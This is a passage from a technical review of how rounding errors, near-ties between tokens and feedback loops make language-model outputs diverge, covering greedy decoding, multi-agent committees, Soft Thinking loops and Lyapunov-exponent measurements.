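$$D(\epsilon)=\frac{|f(x+\epsilon v)-f(x)|}{\epsilon}.$$

As $\epsilon$ shrank, this ratio went through three regimes in the real program, whereas for an exact smooth function it would settle at a fixed value.

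- **No change.** For shifts below about $10^{-10}$, the output stayed the same to the last bit. A 32-bit number near 0.01 has its nearest neighbours about $10^{-9}$ away, so adding $10^{-10}$ leaves it as it was. For one prompt, the threshold was similar in all 4,096 directions tested, although the exact Jacobian stretches the most sensitive direction 615-fold and shrinks the least sensitive one almost to nothing.
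- **Rounding-dominated.** A slightly larger shift survives and changes how later sums are rounded. These rounding differences spread through the layers, and the final change hardly depends on the direction of the shift.
- **Signal-dominated.** With a shift of 0.1, the direction mattered again, and the output moved most in the directions that the exact Jacobian stretches most.

A simple model reproduces the last two regimes. Suppose that the exact function multiplies a shift by 600 and that rounding adds about $10^{-4}$ to the change in the output. Then $D(\epsilon)\approx600+10^{-4}/\epsilon$, which is about 600 for a shift of 0.01, 1,600 for a shift of $10^{-7}$ and a million for a shift of $10^{-10}$.

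The regimes moved to smaller input shifts with 64-bit numbers and to larger ones with 16-bit numbers. This is strong evidence that rounding causes them, since without rounding the function would be the same in every format.

### Large slopes from small jumps

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic. For their main evidence, they moved the embedding in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the length of the step. They used general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and harmful requests from AdvBench, with 100 prompts of each kind for Llama and 10 for GPT-OSS.

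| Model and prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest drift of the output | Mean logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.54 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.62 |

The median is zero because most steps did not change the output. The mean is huge because a few steps made the output jump, and the calculation divides each jump by a far smaller step. For example, a jump of $10^{-4}$ over a step of $10^{-12}$ gives a slope of 100 million. If one step in a hundred produces such a jump, the mean slope is a million. Islam and colleagues give the same explanation. The output drifted by only about 0.0001 to 0.015.

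Their proposed remedy is further evidence that a single pass through the model, though sensitive, is not chaotic in the strict sense. They repeated the calculation with tiny random shifts added to the embedding and averaged the outputs, so that much of the rounding error cancelled. A single run gave a slope above 900, while averaging ten runs gave about 600, close to the exact value of 615. Over Llama's 32 layers, a 615-fold stretch is a finite-time exponent of 0.20 per layer. Part of that stretch may be only a change of scale, if the numbers in the final state are larger than those in the embedding.

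Rounding can still decide which token comes next. Starting from the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues shifted the embedding to a point where the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a square grid around this point that extended $10^{-8}$ in each direction, in steps of $10^{-10}$. The higher-scoring token differed in about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points, compared with about 0.25 per cent for a straight border through the grid and 50 per cent for a coin toss at every point. The areas where one token scored higher were split into roughly 800 pieces. Near the tie, rounding often determined which token scored higher, but the results at neighbouring points were still related.

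Islam and colleagues describe this pattern as fractal, but its detail cannot continue below about $10^{-10}$, where the output stops changing at all.

The 16 per cent figure also comes from a near-tie that the researchers constructed, so it does not show how often rounding changes a token in ordinary use. For the unmodified prompts, the average logit margin was between 0.54 and 0.98, and in three of the four sets it stayed the same to four decimal places throughout the tiny steps. How often rounding changes a token therefore depends on how often a model comes close to a tie as it writes. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text.

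## Experiments on text generation and groups of language models

Two copies of a language model can differ slightly internally and still generate the same text for a long time. Under greedy decoding, each copy outputs only its highest-scoring token, so a small difference in the scores doesn't change the text as long as the same token ranks first in both copies. Eventually the top two scores may be so close that the difference reverses their order. The copies then output different tokens, and each continues from its own version of the text.

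Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Suppose token A leads token B by a logit margin $m$, and a disturbance changes their scores by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$. Then B overtakes A exactly when

$$\Delta_B-\Delta_A>m.$$

A disturbance that raises both scores equally has no effect, however large it is.

One experiment tested how well the margin predicts a change by running models in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats that round differently. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, wrote different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the margin was exactly zero at the first token that differed. The median margin was about 5.9 at matched points in the texts that stayed identical. The rounding error from the earlier layers was about the same in both groups, so it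 did not predict which texts would change.

The condition implies a small margin at the changed token, so an intervention is stronger evidence than finding one. Du and colleagues recomputed the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic for the roughly 1 per cent of tokens with margins below 0.001, and the share of identical texts rose from 41 to 63 per cent. The threshold missed 29 of the 59 changed texts because their margins were larger. Rounding typically shifted the gap between two scores by about 0.04, so even a margin well above 0.001 can be too small to prevent a change.

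Different texts often lead to the same result. TinyLlama gave the same final answer to 58 per cent of the problems. On programming tasks, a model with three billion weights wrote identical code in only 26 per cent of cases, but its two versions passed or failed the tests together in 98 per cent.

### How long a difference stays hidden

If the hidden difference stays roughly the same size while the tokens agree, we can estimate how long the texts remain identical. A difference that shifts the gap between two scores by $\eta$ can reverse only choices with a margin below $\eta$, and the share of such choices is roughly proportional to $\eta$. If it reverses one choice in 200, the texts separate after about 200 tokens on average. A difference ten times smaller would separate them after about 2,000 tokens. In the logistic map, a difference ten times smaller delays the separation by only three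 or four steps.

A small test in *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) is consistent with this estimate. It compared requests processed alone with the same requests processed in a batch of 32, which changes the rounding. The researchers selected three prompts by their margins. In BF16, all three led to a different token within 4 to 14 steps. After that, 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding is about 65,000 times finer, none of the three texts changed within 128 tokens. The margin at the end of the prompt did not predict when the texts would diverge, because each margin applies to only one choice of token.

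Jaca and colleagues followed the hidden phase directly in a 1.5-billion-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They added a tiny random change to the prompt's embeddings, decoded greedily and compared the hidden states of the two copies token by token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the copies chose identical tokens at first. The distance between their hidden states could shrink during this phase, which gives a negative finite-time exponent. When a token differed, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. The other pairs had less regular profiles.

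Only attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so Jaca and colleagues also limited how many tokens back it could reach. With a window of one token, the texts never separated, because nothing from the prompt reached the later tokens. With very short windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they again stayed together, because the changed prompt left the window while the generated tokens were still identical. With long windows, the prompt stayed within the window, and the texts separated after a delay.

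This differs from the usual test for chaos, which disturbs the state once and then lets the system run. A language model with a long window conditions on the changed prompt at every step, so the disturbance continues to affect the output. With medium windows, the resulting difference can disappear once the changed prompt is no longer in the window.

### Stretching and contraction inside a trained transformer

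Jaca and colleagues also measured which parts of the trained model make small differences grow. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which passes each token's vector separately through a small network. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens' vectors, $A$ contains the attention weights and $W$ is a learned matrix, then attention computes $Y=AXW$, and a small change in $X$ has two effects:

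$$\delta Y \approx (\delta A)\,XW + A\,(\delta X)\,W .$$

The second term averages the differences between the copies, so it can amplify them only through $W$. In the first term, the attention weights change, which can have a large effect when the vectors being mixed are far apart, as in the earlier example with the tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$. In the trained model, the largest stretching factor of attention was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The largest factor of the feed-forward blocks was also above 1 in every layer. In all but the first few layers, these blocks stretched even randomly chosen differences on average.

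Normalization counteracts this growth. It divides a vector $x$ by its typical entry size $S$ (the root mean square of its entries), which gives the Jacobian

$$J=\frac1S\left(I-\frac{xx^{\mathsf T}}{|x|^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes any difference that points along $x$, so making a vector 1 per cent longer without turning it leaves its normalized version unchanged. The factor $1/S$ shrinks all other differences where earlier blocks have made the vectors large and enlarges them where the vectors are small. The residual connection also preserves the differences that normalization removes.

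With all the parts together, a small difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. A second model, with 3.8 billion weights, gave similar results for the separate parts and for this pattern across the layers. The experiments on generated text used only the smaller model.

Jaca and colleagues tried to fit exponential growth to the distance between texts, but the fits were poor because the distance grew in jumps. They report no robust overall exponent and use the time until the first different token instead. Their perturbations, which had a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004, were also close to the limit of the number format's precision. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1, where many of the model's internal values lie, are 0.00049 apart. The response was still proportional to the size of the perturbation, so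 rounding did not dominate it, but rounding would have dominated at slightly smaller sizes, as in the regime that Islam and colleagues described.

### A committee that can be replayed exactly

When several models write to each other, a changed token in one model's output also becomes part of the other models' input. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied this in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, using a committee of five agents, all running the same seven-billion-weight model. For 20 rounds, the agents discussed three ways to finance universal health coverage. Each agent read the earlier messages, added its own and stated its preferences, and the committee then made a decision. With greedy decoding and a controlled computer set-up, a replay reproduced every token.

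The researchers then displaced the internal state of one agent in a late layer, once, while it was writing a selected token. They counted a branch if any of the next ten tokens differed from the original. Low-margin tokens branched in 604 of 5,120 trials and high-margin tokens in none of 2,560. One trial in eight was a control without any displacement. The rest depended strongly on its size:

| Displacement, relative to the length of the state | Branches at low-margin tokens | Branches at high-margin tokens |
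|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 10% | 142 of 3,200 (4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 30% | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 100% | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |

The direction of the displacement also mattered. Displacements in the direction that reduces the margin fastest caused a branch in 43 per cent of trials, while equally large ones in the opposite direction did so in 2.5 per cent. This is good evidence that closeness to a tie causes the sensitivity, rather than just being correlated with it.

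All of the trials came from ten low-margin and five high-margin tokens, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of trials. But the contrast also appeared in five other policy questions, where low-margin tokens branched in 542 of 3,640 trials and high-margin ones in 3 of 1,820.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15. In four of them, the agents' preferences or the decision also changed, and three of these four ended with a different final decision. In the other 11, the later agents reached the same preferences from a different text.

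Exact replay therefore does not show that a committee is stable, because the logistic map also gives the same result from the same start, even when it is chaotic.

The counts also do not measure how often deployed committees change their decisions. The rate in practice could be lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for close choices, selected which branches to follow, and used displacements that do not imitate any particular real disturbance. It could also be higher, because a disturbance that affects all 100 turns of a full discussion has many chances to reverse a close choice.

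### Whether interaction amplifies differences

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai did not run a matching test on a single model, so none of this shows that a group is less stable than one model. A study from earlier in the year, *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), comes somewhat closer. It gave a similar committee 20 versions of each of 12 policy cases, differing only in wording or layout. Reruns of the same version were identical, but between versions the preferences moved apart over the rounds, and the decisions often differed. When the agents judged each case once, without discussion, the decisions usually depended less on the wording. This suggests that discussion amplifies differences, but it doesn't separate the effect of other agents from the effect of writing for 20 rounds. A single model that reread its own arguments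 might also amplify them.

They also measured growth rates for committees of commercial models at temperature zero. Here the prompt stayed the same, and the differences came from the companies' servers. The rate is the slope of the logarithm of the average distance between runs, fitted over rounds 3 to 20. These are the results for one health case:

| Committee | Slope per round | Implied growth from round 3 to 20 |
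|---|---|---|
| one model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5-fold |
| one model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5-fold |
| several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 5.0-fold |
| several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4-fold |

These slopes look like Lyapunov exponents, but the distance between runs grew too little to show that the growth was exponential. In the same fit, a distance that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in a random walk, would give a slope of 0.051, and linear growth would give 0.102. The servers can also introduce new differences in every round, so the runs could drift apart without any amplification. Shimao and colleagues call the slope an operational index and do not claim to have proved chaos. Their evidence for feedback is better, because letting the agents read only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 lowered the slope in all four cases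 tested.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It used ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The model was given the same character in either plain or more descriptive wording. Against four fixed strategies, the wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the change was 75 points, from 98 to 23 per cent. Interaction also increased the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

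Interaction can therefore amplify or dampen a difference, depending on the model. Part of the increase may have occurred simply because both players in the two-model games had the new wording. Three of the four fixed strategies also never reacted to the other player's moves, so they could not retaliate against a defection. The experiments changed the description of a character, which is a much larger change than a rounding error.

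Interaction can also produce behaviour that is rare in a single model. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, ran two copies of GPT-2 for 200 rounds and sorted the outputs into three categories. One category made up about 4 per cent of a copy's output in isolation, but about 25 per cent when it received messages from the other copy. The sender stayed at about 4 per cent unless it also received replies. A recorded stream of messages from a third copy had about the same effect, so the increase required outside input but not live feedback. Li and colleagues did not measure an exponent, and a shift in the share of outputs does not show whether nearby runs separate.

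Some groups settle down. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, simulated 150 agents, each with its own list of words. In each step, one agent proposed a word and a language model decided whether the listener accepted it. If it did, both agents dropped all their other words. The theory for two remaining words predicts agreement if

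$$3\pi-2\varphi>1,$$

where $\pi$ is the chance of accepting a word already on the list and $\varphi$ the chance of accepting a new one. Populations of Llama 3.1 and Mistral agents settled on a single word. Phi-3 agents did so at higher temperatures, but at the lowest one they still had several words after 175,000 steps. In a network, according to *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), the connections matter too, because they determine what information reaches each agent.

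When a population reaches full agreement, its dynamics end at a fixed point, which rules out chaos in the long run. The outcome can still be sensitive to small changes, because one early choice could lead two populations to agree on different words.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast infinitely small differences grow, but two different texts differ by at least one token. Hidden states can differ by tiny amounts, but greedy decoding passes on only the chosen token. Even in the loop that Jones studied, which feeds back continuous values, the derivative vanishes as the temperature approaches zero, except near ties. After the first different token, the distance between two texts quickly reaches its maximum, so there are almost no steps over which to average a growth rate.

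Jaca and colleagues also point to irregular recurring patterns and a low fractal dimension in the last layer's hidden states. This is weak evidence for chaos because some of the patterns came from numbered lists and repeated phrases, and the estimated dimension depended on the distance measure. A text that stays on one topic could also keep the hidden states in a small part of the available space.

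A closer match may be "stable chaos", which occurs in systems whose rules contain sudden jumps (Politi and Torcini, 2009, *Stable chaos*). Infinitesimal differences shrink, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative, but a larger difference can cross a jump and spread through the system. The motion is irregular for a long time before it settles into a cycle. In some systems this time grows exponentially with the number of parts, and a chain of 100 units practically never reaches its cycle.

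Text generation has similar jumps at ties between tokens, and Jaca and colleagues observed differences that shrank before the first changed token. But stable chaos also requires the irregular phase to become exponentially longer as the system grows. One could test this in language models by lengthening the context window and measuring how long greedy decoding continues before it loops. None of these studies ran this test. A model that soon starts repeating a phrase, whatever the length of its window, would fail it.

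## Experiments that feed a language model's continuous output back

In ordinary text generation, a language model feeds only the chosen token back as input. Some newer methods feed back a continuous vector instead. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the chosen token with an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If "red" has a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "green". The model does this only while it reasons, then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

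Zhang and colleagues hoped that averaging would keep several lines of reasoning open. They reported accuracy gains of up to 2.5 percentage points, but warned that such unfamiliar inputs can make a model collapse into repetition. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, later tested the plain method on three models with 32 billion weights, and it scored lower on average than ordinary sampling on all three. The averaged vector usually led to almost the same prediction as its most probable token alone. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, also found no benefit from using averaged vectors with models trained on ordinary tokens. They point out that, without added noise, the chain of reasoning is a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt.

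Feeding continuous output back makes the tools of chaos theory easier to apply. Jones turned the method into a true repeated map by holding the prompt fixed and feeding back only the latest averaged vector $x$, which has 896 components in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. An average of embeddings always lies within the region that the embeddings enclose, so the motion is bounded. It is also deterministic and can go on forever, so it can be chaotic in the strict sense.

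The map differs from ordinary text generation, in which the context grows and the model usually samples its tokens. It also differs from Soft Thinking as Zhang and colleagues run it, because their context grows too and they discard improbable tokens before averaging.

### The derivative of the loop

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, $z_t(x)$ its score and $T$ the temperature. One step of the loop is

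$$F(x)=\sum_t p_t\,e_t,\qquad p_t=\frac{e^{z_t(x)/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s(x)/T}}.$$

A small change $\delta$ in $x$ moves the network's final hidden state by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores each token by multiplying its embedding with the hidden state, so the score of token $t$ moves by $e_t\cdot J\delta$. A token gains probability if its score rises by more than the average:

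$$\delta p_t=\frac{p_t}{T}\,(e_t-\bar e)\cdot J\delta ,$$

where $\bar e=F(x)$ is the average embedding. Multiplying each $\delta p_t$ by $e_t$ and adding them up gives the derivative of the whole loop:

$$DF(x)=\frac1T\,C\,J,\qquad C=\sum_t p_t\,(e_t-\bar e)(e_t-\bar e)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings, because a small change in the scores then moves the average embedding a long way. Some larger models use one set of vectors to represent input tokens and another to score output tokens, in which case $C$ is the covariance between the two sets.

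Some related methods have no such factor. As Butt and colleagues describe it, Coconut feeds back the hidden state itself, so the derivative of its loop is $J$ alone. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary scores with a small learned projector. Jones's results about temperature don't cover these methods.

### High and low temperatures

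An example with two tokens whose embeddings are a distance of 1 apart shows how temperature affects the factor $C/T$. The variance along the line between the embeddings is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens.

| Temperature | $C/T$ if one score leads by 2 | $C/T$ if the scores are tied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At high temperature the division by $T$ wins. However the probability is spread, the variance along any direction is at most $D^2/4$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two embeddings. If $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference anywhere in the region, one step of the loop stretches differences by at most $D^2L/(4T)$. Above the temperature

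$$T_*=\tfrac14 D^2L$$

every step therefore brings any two states closer together, and the loop converges to the same fixed point from every start.

At low temperature the leading token takes nearly all the probability, and the variance shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two highest scores. This shrinkage outweighs the growth of $1/T$. In the zero-temperature limit, the loop feeds back one token at a time, so it has finitely many states and must eventually repeat. Near a tie between those scores, however, the factor $C/T$ grows as the temperature falls, so low temperature rules out chaos only for motion that stays away from ties. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9.

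With $D=1.21$ and the largest stretching factors found along the computed trajectories, the proven bound $T_*$ is at least 2,700 for every version of the small model that Jones sampled. That is more than a thousand times the highest temperature that produced chaos in those sweeps. For one version it is at least 56,000. The bound assumes that the probability is split evenly between the two most distant tokens, that the network is at its most sensitive point, and that each step stretches exactly the direction that the previous step produced. A real trajectory almost never meets all these conditions at once.

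The mismatch of directions alone causes a large error. In one set of chaotic runs, a single step could stretch its most sensitive direction about 20-fold, but typical growth was about 1.35-fold per step, an exponent of 0.30. Periodic runs had nearly the same largest one-step factors as chaotic ones. In a sample of 24 runs, it took the product of about twenty consecutive Jacobians to determine reliably whether differences would grow or shrink in the long run.

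For a simpler loop, the corresponding bound is exact. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, replaced the network with a fixed matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, so that the probabilities $x$ become the softmax of $\beta(Wx+b)$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. Since softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, the loop converges to one fixed point if $\beta$ times the norm of $W$ is below 2. Only the effect of $W$ on differences between probabilities counts towards this norm. In a symmetric case with two options, the fixed points satisfy

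$$m=\tanh(\beta m/2),$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two probabilities. Exactly when $\beta$ passes 2, two new fixed points appear, so no larger constant could replace 2.

### Amplification without chaos

The same formula explains why averaged reasoning often collapses onto one token. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, considered a mixture of two tokens, A and B, and let $u$ be the share of A minus the share of B. If the network passes mixtures on perfectly and neither token has an overall advantage, then

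$$u'=\tanh(Lu/2).$$

Here $L$ is the coupling, which measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. All mixtures converge to an even split when $L$ is below 2, but above 2 the token with the larger share comes to dominate. At $L=4$, a split of 50.1 to 49.9 per cent ends at about 98 to 2. In runs with two pretrained models, the measured coupling was above 2 most of the time. Dividing it by a feedback temperature moved the loop across the threshold at about the predicted point.

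This is strong sensitivity to the starting mixture, but it cannot be chaos if the coupling is constant. The function $\tanh(Lu/2)$ always increases with $u$, so successive values move in one direction and converge to a fixed point.

Real networks distort the mixture as well. Backour gave models a vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky" and asked for its colour. Over six such mixtures and ten wordings of the question, the models assigned an average probability of 99.5 per cent to the answer that matched the largest part. Eight trained models all preserved mixtures less well than untrained networks of the same design, so training causes much of the distortion.

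Jones proved that the averaging step cannot by itself produce chaos in a model like Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses the same vectors to read and score tokens. If the transformer passed its input through unchanged, every step would lower an energy function, so the loop could not return to an earlier state. Cycles and chaos therefore require the transformer between the input and the scores.

### Chaos in three model families

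Jones varied both the temperature and the strength of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state. The main vector came from the difference between the model's responses to philosophical and neutral sentences. At each setting, Jones discarded the first 300 steps and used the next 300 to estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent from two nearby copies. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the motion had no period of 32 steps or fewer.

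In the most detailed map of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30 per cent of 262,144 settings met this test. Jones chose the region after looking at earlier scans, so the figure is not typical. Over a much wider range of settings, the share was about 7 per cent. Of 192 chaotic settings drawn at random from the detailed map, 143 did not settle into a cycle within 100,000 steps, and the other 49 did.

Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. With steering, chaos appeared at 21 per cent of the settings tested in Llama-3.3-70B, but at only six of 1,024 in Qwen2.5-72B. Steering in random directions was as effective at producing chaos as steering towards philosophy, so the vector's meaning did not matter. In the small model, all 19 prompts tested produced chaos at some settings, including prompts that consisted of one random vector, but those settings varied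 greatly between prompts.

Periodic windows, ranges of settings in which the loop settles into a cycle, lie between the chaotic settings. Reading off the most probable token at each step gives "is it is it" without end for one cycle and "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph for another. The text can also repeat while the motion is chaotic. In 65 of 182 chaotic runs along one line of settings, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for 2,000 steps while the underlying probabilities kept changing irregularly.

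### Windows, doublings and proofs

As the steering strength changes, the "is it" cycle meets an unstable cycle and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the loop still slows down whenever it passes the place where they were. If $u$ is the position along the critical direction and $\varepsilon$ the distance beyond the vanishing point, one round of the former cycle changes $u$ approximately as follows:

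$$u'=u+a\varepsilon+bu^2 .$$

The change is tiny when $u$ and $\varepsilon$ are small, so a passage can take many rounds. Jones computed $a$ and $b$ from the network's derivatives and predicted the lengths of 48 passages at four such points before running them. Forty-two predictions were correct to within one round. The other six passages, all at the same point, were 3 to 5 per cent shorter than predicted. The agreement is strong evidence that bifurcation theory describes the loop, because Jones did not fit the formula to the passages.

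Jones also followed a three-step cycle through nine period doublings. In many simple maps, each successive period is stable over a shorter range than the last, by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The same factor appears in period doublings of gradient descent. In the language model, the first ratio was 14.9, but later ones were 4.499, 4.621, 4.662, 4.667 and finally 4.6688. A large class of smooth maps share this constant, so the agreement suggests that the 896-dimensional loop behaves almost like a one-variable map during these doublings, but it isn't evidence of anything specific to language.

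Computer-assisted proofs exist for three cycles. They use interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range that is certain to contain it, so rounding can widen the result but cannot make it false. At one setting, Jones proved that the complete stored model, with all its layers and its full vocabulary, has a cycle of exactly eight steps that attracts nearby states. At another setting, a two-step cycle and a three-step cycle both attract nearby states, so the long-run text can depend on the starting vector.

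The evidence for chaos in the language-model loop is numerical. The proofs above do not establish chaos, because Li and Yorke's theorem that period three implies chaos applies only to maps of an interval. In two dimensions, for example, rotation by a third of a turn has orbits of period three but is not chaotic.

### False exponents from rounding

Rounding can make a stable loop look chaotic. Jones uses the two-copy method and resets the copies to a small distance $\varepsilon$ after every step. If rounding gives each copy an independent relative error of about $\sigma$, the copies differ by about $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ after a step even when the true dynamics bring them together. The measured exponent is then roughly

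$$\max\left\{\lambda,\ \ln\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the true one. Suppose that $\lambda=-0.5$ and $\sigma=10^{-7}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ the noise term is −1.96, so the estimate is correct. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ the estimate is 2.65, which looks like violent chaos. The enormous slopes that Islam and colleagues measured arose in a similar way.

The formula suggests checking an exponent by making the starting distance ten times smaller, which raises a false exponent by 2.3 but leaves a real one unchanged. This effect explained false positive exponents in early runs of 70-billion-weight models, which used 32-bit arithmetic for one normalization step. Jones calls the formula a heuristic because rounding can also push a run into a different long-run motion. The main results use 64-bit numbers, and at 448 settings, exponents computed directly from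 the Jacobians agreed with the two-copy estimates to within 0.0041.

An accurate exponent can still reflect the experiment more than the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) studied a ring of tokens in which a model repeatedly replaced each token based on its neighbours. The ring had a sharp transition at a temperature of about 0.44. Below that temperature, the newline token filled most of the ring, because the most probable choice after a newline was another newline. Adding a single start marker to the input reduced the dominant token's share from 74 to 24 per cent, so the transition came from how the ring was built.

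Vera Zúñiga changed the model while keeping the construction fixed, then changed the construction while keeping the model fixed. The growth rate of differences in the ring varied by only 0.051 across ten models, much less than when the temperature and the number of neighbours changed. The rate also changed while a single model was being trained, from slightly negative at step 256 to positive at step 512.

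Jones's main finding partly passes this kind of test. Chaos appeared across models, prompts and steering directions, but the share of chaotic settings depended on the construction as well as the model. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at one in three of the temperatures tested when it received only its latest averaged vector, and at more than four in five when it received the last 8 or 16.

### Changing only the batch

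Jones used the rounding differences that batching causes to test whether the exponents predict real differences between runs. Jones ran each of 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops in Qwen2.5-0.5B twice from the same start in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the program grouped the loops into batches.

| Result of changing the batch | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
| States moved more than 1% apart within 1,500 steps | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
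| Most probable tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 of 192 | 7 of 192 |

The chaotic loops separated at about the time their exponents implied. For example, a rounding difference of $10^{-15}$ that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3 per step reaches 1 per cent after about 100 steps. When Jones kept the shapes of the matrices fixed, all repeated runs were identical to the last bit, so nothing else made the runs differ. Chaotic and periodic loops also behaved differently in three larger models, where all 68 chaotic loops separated but only one of 68 periodic loops did.

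Periodic loops resist only small disturbances. In more than a tenth of them, the copies separated after deliberate changes of $10^{-9}$ or larger, probably because the change pushed one copy towards another cycle. In a 16-bit format common in deployed models, the copies separated within one or two steps in nearly all loops, including periodic ones. A negative exponent therefore does little to prevent separation at the precision most people use.

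The exponent also predicts how two interacting copies behave. Suppose each copy receives a share $c$ of the other's output and $1-c$ of its own. The mixing multiplies a small difference by $1-2c$ at every step, so the difference grows at the rate

$$\lambda+\ln(1-2c).$$

With $\lambda=0.098$, the difference between the copies should shrink once $c$ exceeds 0.046, and two such copies did synchronize at a value of $c$ between 0.045 and 0.05. In a more chaotic case, the copies sometimes suddenly diverged again even above the predicted threshold, because differences can grow faster than average on parts of the trajectory.

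### Effects on answers

A changed reasoning state matters to a user only if it changes the answer. Jones gave two models 96 additions of two-digit numbers, running each problem once alone and once in a batch with three others. The models used a short version of Soft Thinking in which the context grows. Batching changed 56 per cent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers at a temperature of 1 and 55 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's at 1.6. Both were poor settings for the task. The smaller model got 23 of the 96 right, and in nearly half of the larger model's changed cases, one of the two runs gave no number. At a temperature of 2.5, the smaller model got 90 right and the larger got all 96, and no answer changed.

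Feedback caused most of the changed answers. In a further test on 128 addition problems, Jones replaced the model's stored state with that of a reference run before every reasoning step, so that rounding differences could not build up. The share of changed answers fell from 47 to 0.8 per cent in the smaller model and from 41 per cent to zero in the larger one.

However, this effect did not require continuous vectors. On 256 school mathematics problems, changing the batch size altered 21 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking and 17.6 per cent when only the most probable token was fed back, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy was again poor, with at most 30 per cent of answers correct. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning with greedy decoding got 89 per cent right, and changing the batch size altered only 2.3 per cent of its answers.

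Models trained for reasoning did better on these problems, with 74 to 90 per cent correct, but their answers still changed often:

| Model | Changed with Soft Thinking | Changed with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Almost all of these changes came from problems on which at least one run reached its limit of 1,536 steps for reasoning or 256 tokens for the answer. Near the limit, a tiny difference can decide whether the model finishes in time. Where both runs finished, the batch changed 3 of 480 answers with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling. The problems that both runs finished are the easier ones, so the low rate may not hold for harder problems given more time. When Jones raised the reasoning limit to 4,096 steps for the first model and tested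 128 problems, the batch still changed 8.6 per cent of the Soft Thinking answers and 17.2 per cent of the sampled ones.

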